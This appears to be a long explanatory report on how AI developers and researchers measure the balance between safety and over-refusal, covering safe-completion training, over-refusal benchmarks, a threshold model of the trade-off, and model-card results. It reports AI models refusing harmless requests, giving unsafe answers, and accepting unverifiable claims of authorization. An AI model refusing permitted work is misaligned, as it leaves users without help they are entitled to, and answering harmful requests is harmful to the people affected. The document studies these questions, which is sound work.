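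Graders also disagree about how much detail is too much. *ALTSTEER* (2026), which presents a method for getting models to offer constructive alternatives instead of just refusing, used two OpenAI models to check the same responses for leaked harmful information. GPT-4o flagged 7.7% and the smaller GPT-4o-mini flagged 15.8%. Both judges ranked the same method best, so either would do for ranking methods. The choice of judge matters more in training, because a model that learned from the more lenient one would have more room to include risky detail.

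None of this shows that GPT-5 learned to commit mild violations. The scores in the table are invented, and Yuan and colleagues do not report typical values of h and s during training. OpenAI may have set the safety model so that most real violations score close to zero. The formula also works best when the model already has good alternatives, which the supervised stage provides. Finding out what the training did in practice requires looking at the models' answers.

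### A new rule about wrongdoing

Around the time it changed the reward, OpenAI replaced its rule against requests for criminal advice with the test of harm described earlier, which it calls "meaningful facilitation". Graders consider whether the answer gives a procedure, solves a practical problem, discloses sensitive data or contributes ideas for the crime.

Yuan and colleagues argue that the old rule suited early models such as the original GPT-4 but wasted the ability of newer reasoning models to make finer distinctions. The new rule also fits the new reward, which is based on the content of an answer and so needs a policy that describes safe and unsafe content, whereas the old policy mostly described requests.

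Users who state a harmful intent are an exception. The model must withhold from them even general information that it could give anyone else, so it still judges their requests.

Changing the definition of a violation can change a model's score even when its answers stay the same. Suppose a model answers 1,000 requests about wrongdoing and 120 of its answers break the old policy. If 50 of those are broad overviews that the new policy allows, regrading the same answers would raise the pass rate from 88% to 93%. A new policy can also prohibit answers that the old one allowed. o3's full answer to the engineering version of the fireworks question was arguably acceptable under a rule about requests, since nothing in the question's wording showed bad intent, but it is a clear violation under a rule about answers.

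This complicates the comparison between o3 and GPT-5. Grading both models against one policy ensures that their scores use the same definition. But GPT-5 was trained on the new approach and o3 was not, so o3 may have lost points for following the rules it was taught. OpenAI also ran two checks that did not use its policy.

### What OpenAI found

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models on the roughly 9,000 ChatGPT prompts described earlier. The controlled pair was two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, with the same architecture, amount of safety training and non-safety training data. They differed only in whether they were trained to refuse or to give safe completions. The production pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. That comparison is closer to what users experienced, but the two models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability.

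A grader sorted the prompts by intent into benign, dual-use and malicious. In the production pair, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3 in all three categories, with gains of 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts but left it about the same on benign and malicious ones.

The controlled result supports OpenAI's main claim, since the method was designed for dual-use requests. But the 10-point gain on malicious prompts did not appear when only the safety training changed, which raises doubt about what caused it. GPT-5 Thinking may have improved on those prompts for other reasons, or the method may work better in a more capable model. Yuan and colleagues favor the second explanation. Comparing two versions of a larger model that differ only in their safety training could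 settle this.

The line between dual-use and malicious prompts is also blurry. Yuan and colleagues note that their intent grader is cautious and labels some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious.

Helpfulness, scored from 1 to 4, also rose. The largest increase in the controlled pair was more than a full point, on malicious prompts. A model can gain a full point there while still refusing, because a bare refusal scores 1 and a reply that teaches the user something about safety scores 2.

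In one of the checks that did not use OpenAI's policy, people compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about wrongdoing. Three to five reviewers judged each pair of answers by their own idea of what was safe, without knowing which model had written which answer.

| Human judgment | Refusal-trained version | Safe-completion version | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
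| Share of comparisons judged more helpful | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

These reviewers never saw the policy, so the new definition of wrongdoing can't directly explain their preference. But the safety gains are modest and much smaller than the helpfulness gains. OpenAI recruited reviewers with a good record on office-type knowledge work, who might not recognize a dangerous detail in a technical answer.

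### Fewer failures and milder failures

The other check measured how much harm an unsafe answer could do. A reasoning model, which was not given OpenAI's policy either, rated the severity of each answer as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. In both pairs, the safe-completion model's unsafe answers were rated less severe.

The clearest figures come from a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risks. Of o3's unsafe answers, 42.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's (11.0% moderate and 3.7% high).

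Percentages like these can mislead because they are calculated only from the unsafe answers. Suppose a model gives 20 unsafe answers, 8 of them serious, and its successor gives 50, again with 8 serious. The serious share falls from 40% to 16%, but users receive as many serious failures as before and 30 more mild ones.

On biology, GPT-5 Thinking gave fewer unsafe answers than o3, and those answers were less severe on average. Its failure rate would have had to almost triple to cancel out the drop in severity. In the controlled pair, the two models were about equally safe on the biology prompts, and the safe-completion version was about half a point more helpful. Yuan and colleagues also charted severity as a share of all answers to the main set of prompts, which accounts for changes in the failure rate, and found the same shift towards milder harm.

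Whether a mild failure matters less than a severe one depends on the subject. If a vague description of a pathogen leaves out the steps that make it dangerous, the reader is still far from being able to hurt anyone. But mild failures can add up over twenty follow-up questions, and scoring each reply separately would not capture that.

### A regression in a footnote

Yuan and colleagues report one exception in the controlled pair, where the safe-completion version did slightly worse than the refusal-trained version on malicious prompts about wrongdoing. In a footnote, they call this a "small regression" and add that the extra failures are "likely" to be less severe. In a chart caption in the appendix, however, they write that safety increased or held steady in every category.

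The result matters because a refusal handles these requests best. If someone clearly wants help with a crime, a bare refusal is safe, but a model that has learned to add context and alternatives has more chances to include something it shouldn't. This could plausibly explain the regression, though Yuan and colleagues did not test it.

The regression disappears in the overall result for malicious prompts, where a noticeable gain in the hate category offset it.

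The claim that the extra failures were mild is reasonable but not fully supported. The severity charts separate answers by intent but not by category. They show that unsafe answers to malicious prompts became milder overall, but not that the extra ones about wrongdoing were mild. The human reviewers judged only answers about wrongdoing, but their published scores combine malicious prompts with benign and dual-use ones, so they don't settle the question either.

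Another limitation is that Yuan and colleagues averaged helpfulness scores over safe answers only. They did this to avoid giving a model credit for helpful but unsafe answers, such as a bomb recipe, but it means that two models' averages can cover different sets of prompts. Suppose a model answers ten prompts safely, scoring 3 for helpfulness on six of them and 1 on the other four, for an average of 2.2. Its successor gives the same answers to the first six prompts but unsafe answers to the other four. Those four are excluded, so average helpfulness rises to 3.0 although no safe answer improved. Readers therefore have to look at the safety and helpfulness scores together, which the published charts allow.

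The tests covered a narrow range of subjects. Wrongdoing made up 67% of the prompts, hate 14%, sensitive information 10% and erotic content 9%. The tests had no category for self-harm or mental health.

### Tests from outside OpenAI

Other researchers have since tested how well models handle ambiguous requests. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 115 sets of prompts. Each set has a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, plus four rewordings of the dual-use version. The team ran 20 models on the prompts and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade the answers.

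Grouping the prompts lets us check whether a model is safe on all three versions of a task. Suppose a model is tested on three tasks and fails three of the nine prompts. Its average safety is 67% however the failures are distributed. If all three failures are on one task, the model handled two of the three tasks safely, but if there is one failure on each task, it handled none safely. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model from Meta, had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 was more consistent across versions of the same task.

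GPT-5.4 also came first on a combined measure that multiplies helpfulness by safety, scoring 0.56 against an average of 0.42. The measure is much like OpenAI's reward, except that safety is scored as either 0 or 1. The results support the idea that models can be careful without becoming useless, since models that stayed safe on both the benign and the dual-use version of a task gave only slightly less helpful answers to the dual-use one.

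The team's results cast doubt on the advice to keep risky answers general. Across the 20 models, 58% of the high-level answers to dual-use requests were unsafe, compared with 52% of answers that simply did what the user asked. Only 19% were unsafe when the model turned the request into a safer task and helped with that in detail. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that a general answer can still reveal how something works or where its weak points are.

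Those percentages do not prove that changing the style of an answer would make it safer. The style of each answer was not assigned, and the models may have given general answers to the harder requests. Claude may also have marked as unsafe some broad overviews that OpenAI's policy deliberately allows. Still, GPT-5's fireworks reply, with its supplier checklist, fits the safer pattern.

Models are still sensitive to wording, as o3 was. When models answered five wordings of the same dual-use request, only 53% of the sets got five safe answers. Another 21% got five unsafe ones, and in the remaining 25%, whether the answer was safe depended on the wording. GPT-5.4's helpfulness varied little between wordings when its answers were safe, but much more when unsafe answers counted as zero. This suggests that small changes in phrasing changed whether its answers were safe.

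Uppaal and colleagues also investigated why the models gave unsafe answers. They showed each model the prompts it had failed, without its earlier answers, and asked whether the right response was a full answer, a limited one or a refusal. Some models often chose the full answer, so they had missed the risk. GPT-5.4 more often recognized that it should hold back, although it hadn't done so when answering. We might expect roughly this behavior from a model that learned the policy but was also rewarded for being helpful, though the experiment can't show that the reward caused it.

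Other tests give very different numbers, partly because they define a safe completion differently. On *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which combines text with images, the GPT-5 family had the highest safe-completion rate of any group of models, but averaged only 7.9%. A response counts as a safe completion only if it does the harmless part of the task and explicitly warns about harmful content in the image.

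*Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on health questions, including some about self-harm. GPT-5 refused 67% of the hardest harmless prompts and 77% of those about self-harm. These figures may overstate how often GPT-5, which was trained to avoid bare refusals, gives them in response to harmless health questions. The hardest set contains only prompts that at least ten of the 30 models had refused, and the team identified refusals by searching for key phrases. GPT-5's fireworks reply begins with "Sorry" and then offers several kinds of help, so a search like this would probably count it as a refusal.

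A second measure in the same study supports the same conclusion. Another AI model, Grok-4, rated how much help each answer contained, and the GPT models scored well despite their many apparent refusals. Some of the prompts are also less harmless than their label suggests. Fifteen models understandably refused one that asks for a scheme to reinterpret the colors in skin images so that they support an "illusory" story about a mole.

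### When the danger lies in the user's state

Safe-completion training may work better for requests for dangerous information than for conversations with people in distress, but Yuan and colleagues did not test this hypothesis.

Instructions for making a poison are dangerous because of what they contain, so leaving out the key steps makes the answer safer for everyone who might read it. In a conversation about self-harm, the danger often comes from the user's condition. Telling someone that it's fine to want to be alone tonight is kind to most people but could be a serious mistake if the person is suicidal. That reply contains no harmful detail for a grader to penalize.

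Kempermann and colleagues' study supports part of this. An AI judge rated the same advice as less safe when it was told that the user was highly vulnerable. For users with few vulnerabilities, the extra information left the ratings the same or raised them slightly. A judge that sees only the answer and a short question in effect grades the answer for an average person. But the study did not cover self-harm, and nobody trained a model on the ratings.

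Omissions are another weak point. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of dangerous omissions in medical advice, points out that most safety tests look for harm in what a model says and miss harm from what it leaves out. In OpenAI's formula, an omission lowers s only if the policy treats it as a violation. Otherwise it can only lower h. A gentle reply that fails to mention emergency help might get h = 0.5 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.50, more than the bare refusal in the earlier table would get.

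Good graders are also hard to find for these conversations. *aipsy-judge* (2026), which compared AI judges with a psychologist, describes a case in which a user had the means of self-harm in hand. The assistant responded warmly and tried to calm the user, but did not suggest outside help or involve a parent who was present. Gemini, as the judge, gave the reply a 5 for crisis handling and called it exemplary. Claude made the opposite kind of error, flagging about twice as many problems as the psychologist did. A reward model that made Gemini's error would train an assistant to comfort users in crisis without connecting them to help.

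There are also good reasons to think that training for safe completions could improve responses about self-harm. OpenAI's reward models receive the user's prompt as well as the answer, so their scores can take signs of distress into account. The definition of indirect helpfulness explicitly includes the user's well-being. Bare refusals are also a particularly bad way to treat someone in crisis, a point *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) makes about self-harm. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* reports that only 524 examples were enough to teach a model to respond supportively, even when the user had disguised the request. If this result holds more widely, self-harm could be one of the subjects where moving away from refusals helps most.

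*Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in mental health conversations, counts a reply as a refusal if it steers the user to a different topic and doesn't meet their reasonable expectations. The user might feel that yet another person or machine is changing the subject, even if a grader sees a well-written set of alternatives.

Tests of GPT-5 on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders have produced conflicting results. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) reports that all 2,000 of GPT-5's replies to a simple set of prompts were safe, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate found harmful content in 63 of 120 replies, according to Futurism. Neither result isolates the effect of safe-completion training. To measure that effect, researchers could test the two models from OpenAI's controlled comparison in long conversations with simulated users in distress, and ask clinicians who can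 see the user's full history to grade the replies.

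## What reducing unnecessary refusals does to harmful requests

Safe-completion training is one way to refuse fewer honest users. Developers also work on over-refusal more directly by training models to answer harmless requests that earlier versions declined. Either approach can change how a model handles harmful requests, and the change can be much larger in some subjects than in others.

Over-refusal harms users. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), a large test of over-refusal, gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A model that declines leaves the shopkeeper without useful advice. Some refusals are also insulting. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Meta's Llama-3-8B replied that it could not give a response that someone might find discriminatory.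 A refusal can also seriously harm people in distress.

Over-refusals don't lower a not_unsafe score, and ordinary tests of ability don't reveal them either. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) examined two defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. With either defense, the model refused fewer than 1% of science, math and coding test questions. On XSTest's harmless prompts, the same defenses raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points.

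### Testing with harmless requests that look harmful

For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 clearly safe prompts by hand, 25 for each of ten ways a safe question can resemble a dangerous one. Some use a word with two meanings, while others ask about violence in a video game or a fictional character's private data. A model that answered everything would get a perfect score on these, so the team also wrote 200 unsafe prompts by changing as few words in the safe ones as possible, such as replacing a Python process with a person in a question about killing it.

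The researchers read the answers themselves and counted a reply that only offered alternatives as a full refusal. They counted a reply as a partial refusal if it both refused and answered, as when a model objected to "killing time" at an airport and then suggested ways to do it.

| Model | Safe prompts fully refused | Safe prompts partially refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
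| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. Without one, Mistral's model hardly ever refused a safe prompt, but it also complied with the most unsafe ones. Adding safety instructions reduced the unsafe answers but brought back unnecessary refusals.

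GPT-4 struck the best balance and refused all but one of the unsafe prompts. Its average rate of unnecessary refusals was low, but it fully refused 52% of the questions about fictional characters' private information, such as James Bond's social security number. Röttger and colleagues concluded that models over-refuse because of "lexical overfitting", meaning they react too strongly to particular words.

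By 2024, newer models could answer nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts, so Cui and colleagues built a larger and harder test automatically. They had Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories and rewrite each one as five harmless prompts that might still trigger a refusal. Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, including about 1,000 hard ones that at least three leading models had refused. The team added 600 toxic prompts to identify models that answer everything.

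The voting was good but imperfect. The team estimates that up to 1.8% of the prompts that passed, or about 1,400 of the 80,000, could still be harmful. That is more than the number of prompts in the whole hard subset. Because the hard subset was made by picking prompts that several models refused, some of the harmful prompts may be concentrated there, and a few of the refusals on it may be correct.

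Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found that those that refused toxic prompts more often also tended to refuse harmless prompts more often. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo refused both kinds of prompt less often. The table shows how often two of these versions refused harmless prompts from the hard subset.

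| Category | March 2023 version | January 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 33.8% | 1.4% |
| Sexual | 48.1% | 2.5% |
| Self-harm | 53.6% | 14.4% |
| Privacy | 63.1% | 22.2% |
| All ten categories | 57.4% | 12.7% |

The January 2024 version refused only 62% of the toxic prompts. Cui and colleagues report that the GPT-3.5 family was most likely to accept toxic prompts about sex and hate. The last version had also almost stopped refusing harmless prompts in those two categories. Mistral's models show a similar pattern. They refused about 2% of the harmless sexual prompts, the lowest rate for any category, and tended to accept more than half of the toxic ones.

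Later tests cover longer conversations and speech. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extends XSTest to 580 safe and unsafe prompts and adds a second test of multi-turn dialogues. *AOR-Bench* (2026) uses spoken requests, and the model Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of the harmless ones. So over-refusal can still be common where models have had less training, even though the best text models now do well on older tests.

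### A threshold on how harmful a request seems

Suppose a model gives every request a score for how harmful it seems and refuses any request that scores above a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the model refuse fewer harmless requests and answer more harmful ones. How many more depends on how closely the two kinds of request resemble each other, which varies by subject. Someone planning a scam usually asks for different things from someone trying to avoid one, but a novelist and a propagandist may ask for nearly the same hateful speech.

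This example uses invented numbers for two categories, fraud and hate. In each category, the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow separate bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 10. Harmless requests average 30 in both categories. Harmful requests average 60 in fraud and 50 in hate, so the overlap with harmless requests is greater in hate. Both categories share one threshold. The table gives the number of errors per 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests in each category.

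| Threshold | Fraud: harmless refused | Fraud: harmful answered | Hate: harmless refused | Hate: harmful answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 16 | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 45 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 31 |

Raising the threshold from 40 to 45 avoids nine false refusals in each category, but the model also answers roughly five more harmful requests in fraud and 15 more in hate.

The exchange rate is the number of extra harmful answers for each false refusal avoided. For a very small change in the threshold, and equal numbers of harmless and harmful requests, it equals the height of the harmful curve divided by the height of the harmless curve at that point. With bell curves of the same width, this works out to

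exchange rate = e^(d(t − m)/σ²)

Here t is the threshold, d is the distance between the two averages, m is their midpoint and σ is the standard deviation. At a threshold of 45, the rate is 1 in fraud and about 2.7 in hate. The rate also rises with t, so each further cut in false refusals lets through more harmful requests than the last.

In real use, harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. If there were 1,000 harmless requests for every harmful one, the same change would avoid about 2,100 false refusals for each extra harmful answer in fraud, and about 600 in hate. A developer might accept both trade-offs, or only the one in fraud, depending on how much damage one harmful answer could do.

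A separate threshold for each category would help. If the developer used a threshold of 45 for fraud and left the one for hate at 40, the model would refuse 23 harmless requests and answer 23 harmful ones across the two categories. With a shared threshold of 45, it would refuse 14 harmless requests and answer 38 harmful ones.

Some developers already set stricter limits for certain subjects or users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says the company chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity, where the new model is more capable, so the classifiers that screen Fable 5.1's exchanges will continue to block some benign uses. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the company trained the model to be able to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from people it has flagged as potentially high risk.

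Adding a system prompt can also work like moving a threshold, increasing refusals of both toxic and harmless prompts. When Cui and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 Turbo to be both helpful and safe, it refused around 35% more of the toxic prompts but also around 55% more of the harmless ones. The same kind of instruction made Mistral Large refuse around 20% more of the toxic prompts and only 10% more of the harmless ones.

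A single refusal threshold can't explain every result, though. *AOR-Bench* reports that telling models to scrutinize requests, instead of telling them to be helpful, made some models refuse more often but had little effect on others or reduced their refusals in certain categories.

### Better discrimination

A model can refuse fewer harmless requests and also answer fewer harmful ones if it gets better at telling the two apart. In the example, suppose training raises the average score of harmful fraud requests from 60 to 75. With a threshold of 45, the model would then refuse 7 in 100 harmless fraud requests and answer almost no harmful ones, which is better on both counts than the old model with its threshold at 40.

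OR-Bench contains a likely example of this. GPT-4 Turbo and the last version of GPT-3.5 Turbo both refused 12.7% of the hard harmless prompts, but the GPT-4 models were much better at rejecting toxic prompts. If two models have the same rate of false refusals but different rates of harmful answers, they must differ in more than their refusal threshold.

How well models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones also helps explain why two large studies seem to disagree. Al Hasan and Biswas audited 21 models with public weights and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful answers (r = −0.032). Some of their results on OR-Bench's prompts are below.

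| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts given an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-7B seem to have different thresholds for refusing, since one was better at refusing harmful requests and the other at answering harmless ones. But Qwen-2.5-7B did better than Airavata-7B, an Indian model, on both. When models vary this much in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones, the overall correlation may not show the trade-off even if every model faces it.

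The studies also measured different things. Cui and colleagues counted how many toxic prompts a model refused. Al Hasan and Biswas counted how many led to unsafe content, so a model could pass their test by answering a toxic prompt safely. They also found that judgments of harmful answers varied substantially depending on which AI model did the judging, while judgments of over-refusal were stable. Neither correlation predicts what will happen when a developer makes a particular model less cautious. Comparing successive versions of the same model, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, provides better evidence.

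Several research groups have tried to train models to better distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which proposes one such method, describes the usual difficulty, which is that strengthening safety training so that a model refuses toxic prompts more often can also make it refuse prompts that only seem toxic far more often. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the cause inside the model by measuring how much of the training signal from harmful examples falls within a "refusal subspace", a limited set of internal directions associated with refusing. If most of the signal falls there, the training strengthens refusal in general, and the model also refuses harmless requests that activate the same directions.

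Another approach is to add harmless lookalikes to the training data. *Safety for Whom?* (2026, a different paper from Kempermann and colleagues' *Safe for Whom?*) uses 18 types of harmless prompts that look dangerous, including satire, political metaphors and historical discussion. One filter removes prompts that are harmful, and a second removes any prompt that the model being trained did not answer properly. The second filter keeps out bad examples, but it also drops the harmless prompts that the model refuses most consistently, which are the ones it most needs to be trained on.

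Researchers can also change a model's internal signals directly, or use them to decide what to block. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) changes them directly. It plots existing defenses by how many malicious prompts they reject and how many benign ones they wrongly refuse. Both figures are necessary because an edit that simply weakens refusal would look successful if tested only on harmless prompts.

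*Beyond the Prompt* takes the second approach. Its detector, ReFuse, combines a score for the prompt with a score for the response and sets the threshold for both together. ReFuse raised the model's refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts from 12.22% without any defense to 15.56%, a much smaller increase than the two older defenses caused.

### Anthropic's tests of harmful and benign requests

Anthropic tests its models on harmful requests and, separately, on benign requests about sensitive topics. In September 2026, it called the results for Claude Mythos 5.1 "mixed" compared with those for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. In longer conversations, it did about as well as Mythos 5.

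A higher threshold for refusal would produce more harmful answers like these. Confirming that explanation would also require evidence that false refusals fell, and a model that "rarely" over-refuses may do so no less often than its predecessor. Anthropic's summary of the results also doesn't name the subjects in which harmful answers increased.

For the previous generation, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal and results generally similar to those of earlier models. It also reported some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and room for improvement in some areas of child safety.

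Anthropic found that instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service, improved both generations' answers. A business that builds its own product on the model doesn't automatically get those instructions.

### Google's Gemini models

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) is the clearest case of a developer linking more violations to fewer refusals. Google had trained the model to follow instructions more closely, and wrote that its new models were more willing to engage with prompts that earlier ones may have wrongly refused. Compared with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model's score for following instructions while remaining safe rose by 33.5%. In automated tests, its violations of Google's safety policies also rose, by 8.7% for text and 12.9% for images. Google describes these as absolute changes, so they are probably percentage points.

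Google reviewed the flagged answers by hand and concluded that the losses were overwhelmingly either false positives (acceptable answers that the grader had flagged) or "not egregious". The real violations mostly involved explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content in creative work such as historical fiction. A separate team tested the model with prompts its developers had not seen and found its safety similar to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

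This explanation is plausible, and it fits the threshold model well. Harmless and harmful requests are hard to tell apart in fiction, so a model that refuses less should start answering harmful requests there first. But Google doesn't say how many of the flagged answers were false positives. The grader presumably misjudged some of the older model's answers too, so false positives can explain the increase only if the new model's answers caused more of them.

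Google also tested an April preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gives a rough idea of how much text violations rose as instruction following improved. Compared with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the preview scored 30.1 points higher in instruction following and 4.1 points higher in text violations. The final version gained only another 3.4 points in instruction following, while text violations rose by another 4.6 points. The threshold model predicts this pattern when a developer keeps loosening the same boundary, although Google may have changed other things between the two versions.

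Newer cards report unjustified refusals directly. The table adds results from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). All figures are percentage-point changes from the older model, and negative numbers are improvements.

| Comparison | Text violations | Multilingual violations | Image violations | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
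| 2.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash | +8.7 | +1.55 | +12.9 | not reported |
| 3 Flash and 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 | −10.4 |
| 3.7 Flash and 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | +0.84 |
| 3.8 Flash and 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 | +1.1 |

Each row compares two models, but the rows can't be added together because the tests change between model cards. Gemini 3 Flash did better than its predecessor on both text violations and unjustified refusals. Moving the refusal threshold would improve one and worsen the other, so this suggests the model became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

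Gemini 3.7 Flash did slightly worse than 3.6 Flash on both measures, though the difference may be noise. Google DeepMind described the two models' performance as similar.

It used the same word for Gemini 3.8 Flash, although violations in multilingual tests rose by 5.4 points. It did mention a regression in languages other than English, which it called slight. Unjustified refusals also rose. None of these cards breaks the results down by policy.

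### GPT-6 Astra's chart

OpenAI claims a "Pareto improvement" for GPT-6 Astra, meaning that the model got better on at least one of two measures without getting worse on the other. OpenAI's chart compares models on these measures, which are how safely they handle harmful requests and how helpful they are on legitimate ones. OpenAI says Astra does better than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, and is less likely to refuse harmless requests or lecture users with unnecessary caveats.

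If the claim holds, Astra did more than move its refusal threshold. But according to OpenAI's description of the chart, each measure combines requests from many subjects, so behavior on one subject can get worse while both measures improve.

In the fraud and hate example, suppose the harmful part of a test has 900 requests about fraud and 100 about hate. The old model, with its threshold at 40, answers about 20 of the fraud requests and 16 of the hate requests, or 36 in all. The new model is better at recognizing fraud, so it gives harmful fraud requests an average score of 75, and its developer raises the shared threshold to 45. The new model answers one fraud request and 31 hate requests, or 32 in all. False refusals fall from 16% to 7% in both categories. A chart of the totals would show fewer harmful requests answered and fewer false refusals, although the new model answers nearly twice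 as many harmful requests about hate.

OpenAI's separate table of safety results by category is a check against this, but it covers only safety. OpenAI describes no matching breakdown for legitimate requests, so readers can't tell whether an improved score on self-harm, for example, would reflect better judgment or just more refusals.

### How much of the trade-off training can remove

One view is that most of the trade-off comes from models misjudging requests, so better training should remove it. The history of the tests supports this. Many early refusals were responses to a word such as "kill" or "coke", a mistake newer models rarely make. On OR-Bench's hard subset, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus refused 91.0% of the harmless prompts, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 43.8%. Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemini 3 Flash are further evidence that a model can be less restrictive without giving more harmful answers.

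The other view is that the trade-off returns in ambiguous subjects but is hidden, partly because of what the tests leave out. XSTest contains only prompts that are clearly safe or clearly unsafe, and Cui and colleagues removed prompts that most of their AI judges considered harmful. A model can do very well on these sets without getting better at handling requests that careful people would disagree about. Those requests are closer to the sexual and hateful fiction that caused trouble for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

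When a fireworks technician and a bomb-maker send the same words, any score based on those words alone will be the same for both, no matter how much the model is trained.

Refusing more prompts about a subject doesn't necessarily make up for a model's difficulty in telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. In Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, its highest rate for any group. It still gave unsafe answers to 0.19% of toxic prompts about Jewish people, compared with 0.04% of those about Muslims. Both rates are very low, but the extra refusals of harmless prompts about Jewish people didn't come with a lower rate of unsafe answers.

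The first view therefore seems right where the wording of a request reveals its purpose, and the second where it doesn't. When the wording is ambiguous, further progress has to come from information beyond the request. OpenAI tested Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. It reported significant gains, and also tested a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 raises concerns about the purpose of a request earlier in a conversation than previous models did, which gives an honest user a chance to explain.

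Users' explanations can be false, though. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorization that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. A model that relies on what users say about themselves will refuse fewer honest people but will also be easier to deceive.

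## Mental health and self-harm: the GPT-5 case

A published score can reveal problems only in subjects the developer tested. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its baseline tests did not yet include mental health or emotional reliance, the two categories it added in October. OpenAI later said it had noted in the launch system card that it was still working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress.

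The table below shows how adding them changes the average score for the August 15 version of the default model and for the October 3 update.

### Two missing categories

| Production Benchmarks | August 15 version | October 3 version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Mean of the 11 older categories | 0.810 | 0.864 |
| Mean of all 13 categories | 0.746 | 0.878 |

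OpenAI published the category scores. The means are simple averages of them.

The August model averages 0.81 without the two new categories and 0.75 with them, although its answers are the same. Readers in August could not have estimated the difference. The 13-category mean could have been anywhere from 0.69, if the model had failed every conversation in the untested categories, to 0.84, if it had passed them all.

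For the October model, the new categories raise the mean instead of lowering it, because OpenAI had worked on both subjects by then. They also account for about two-thirds of the total improvement between the two versions. An average can therefore omit a subject that a model handles badly, then include it once a newer model handles it well. To its credit, OpenAI published the August scores too. If it had tested only the new version, readers would have seen 0.926 and had no reason to suspect an earlier problem.

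Besides the small drop in its extremism score, the update's accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.44 on SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 short factual questions.

The score of 0.273 shows that OpenAI's earlier tests had missed a problem. It does not establish that GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o, because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4o's score on either new test. GPT-4o might have scored even lower. The improvement over GPT-4o that OpenAI reported in August suggests this, though it came from a different measurement.

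Another reason the August score is low is that OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the test, which can exaggerate an improvement. Two models might each answer 10% of conversations badly, but not the same 10%. On a test made up only of the first model's failures, the first would score close to zero and the second about 90%, although they are equally good.

OpenAI built its tests around the failures of "existing models" without saying which models, so the size of this effect is unclear. On the mental health test, the share of bad answers fell by 90% between August and October. For challenging conversations in live traffic, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates a smaller but still large fall of 65%.

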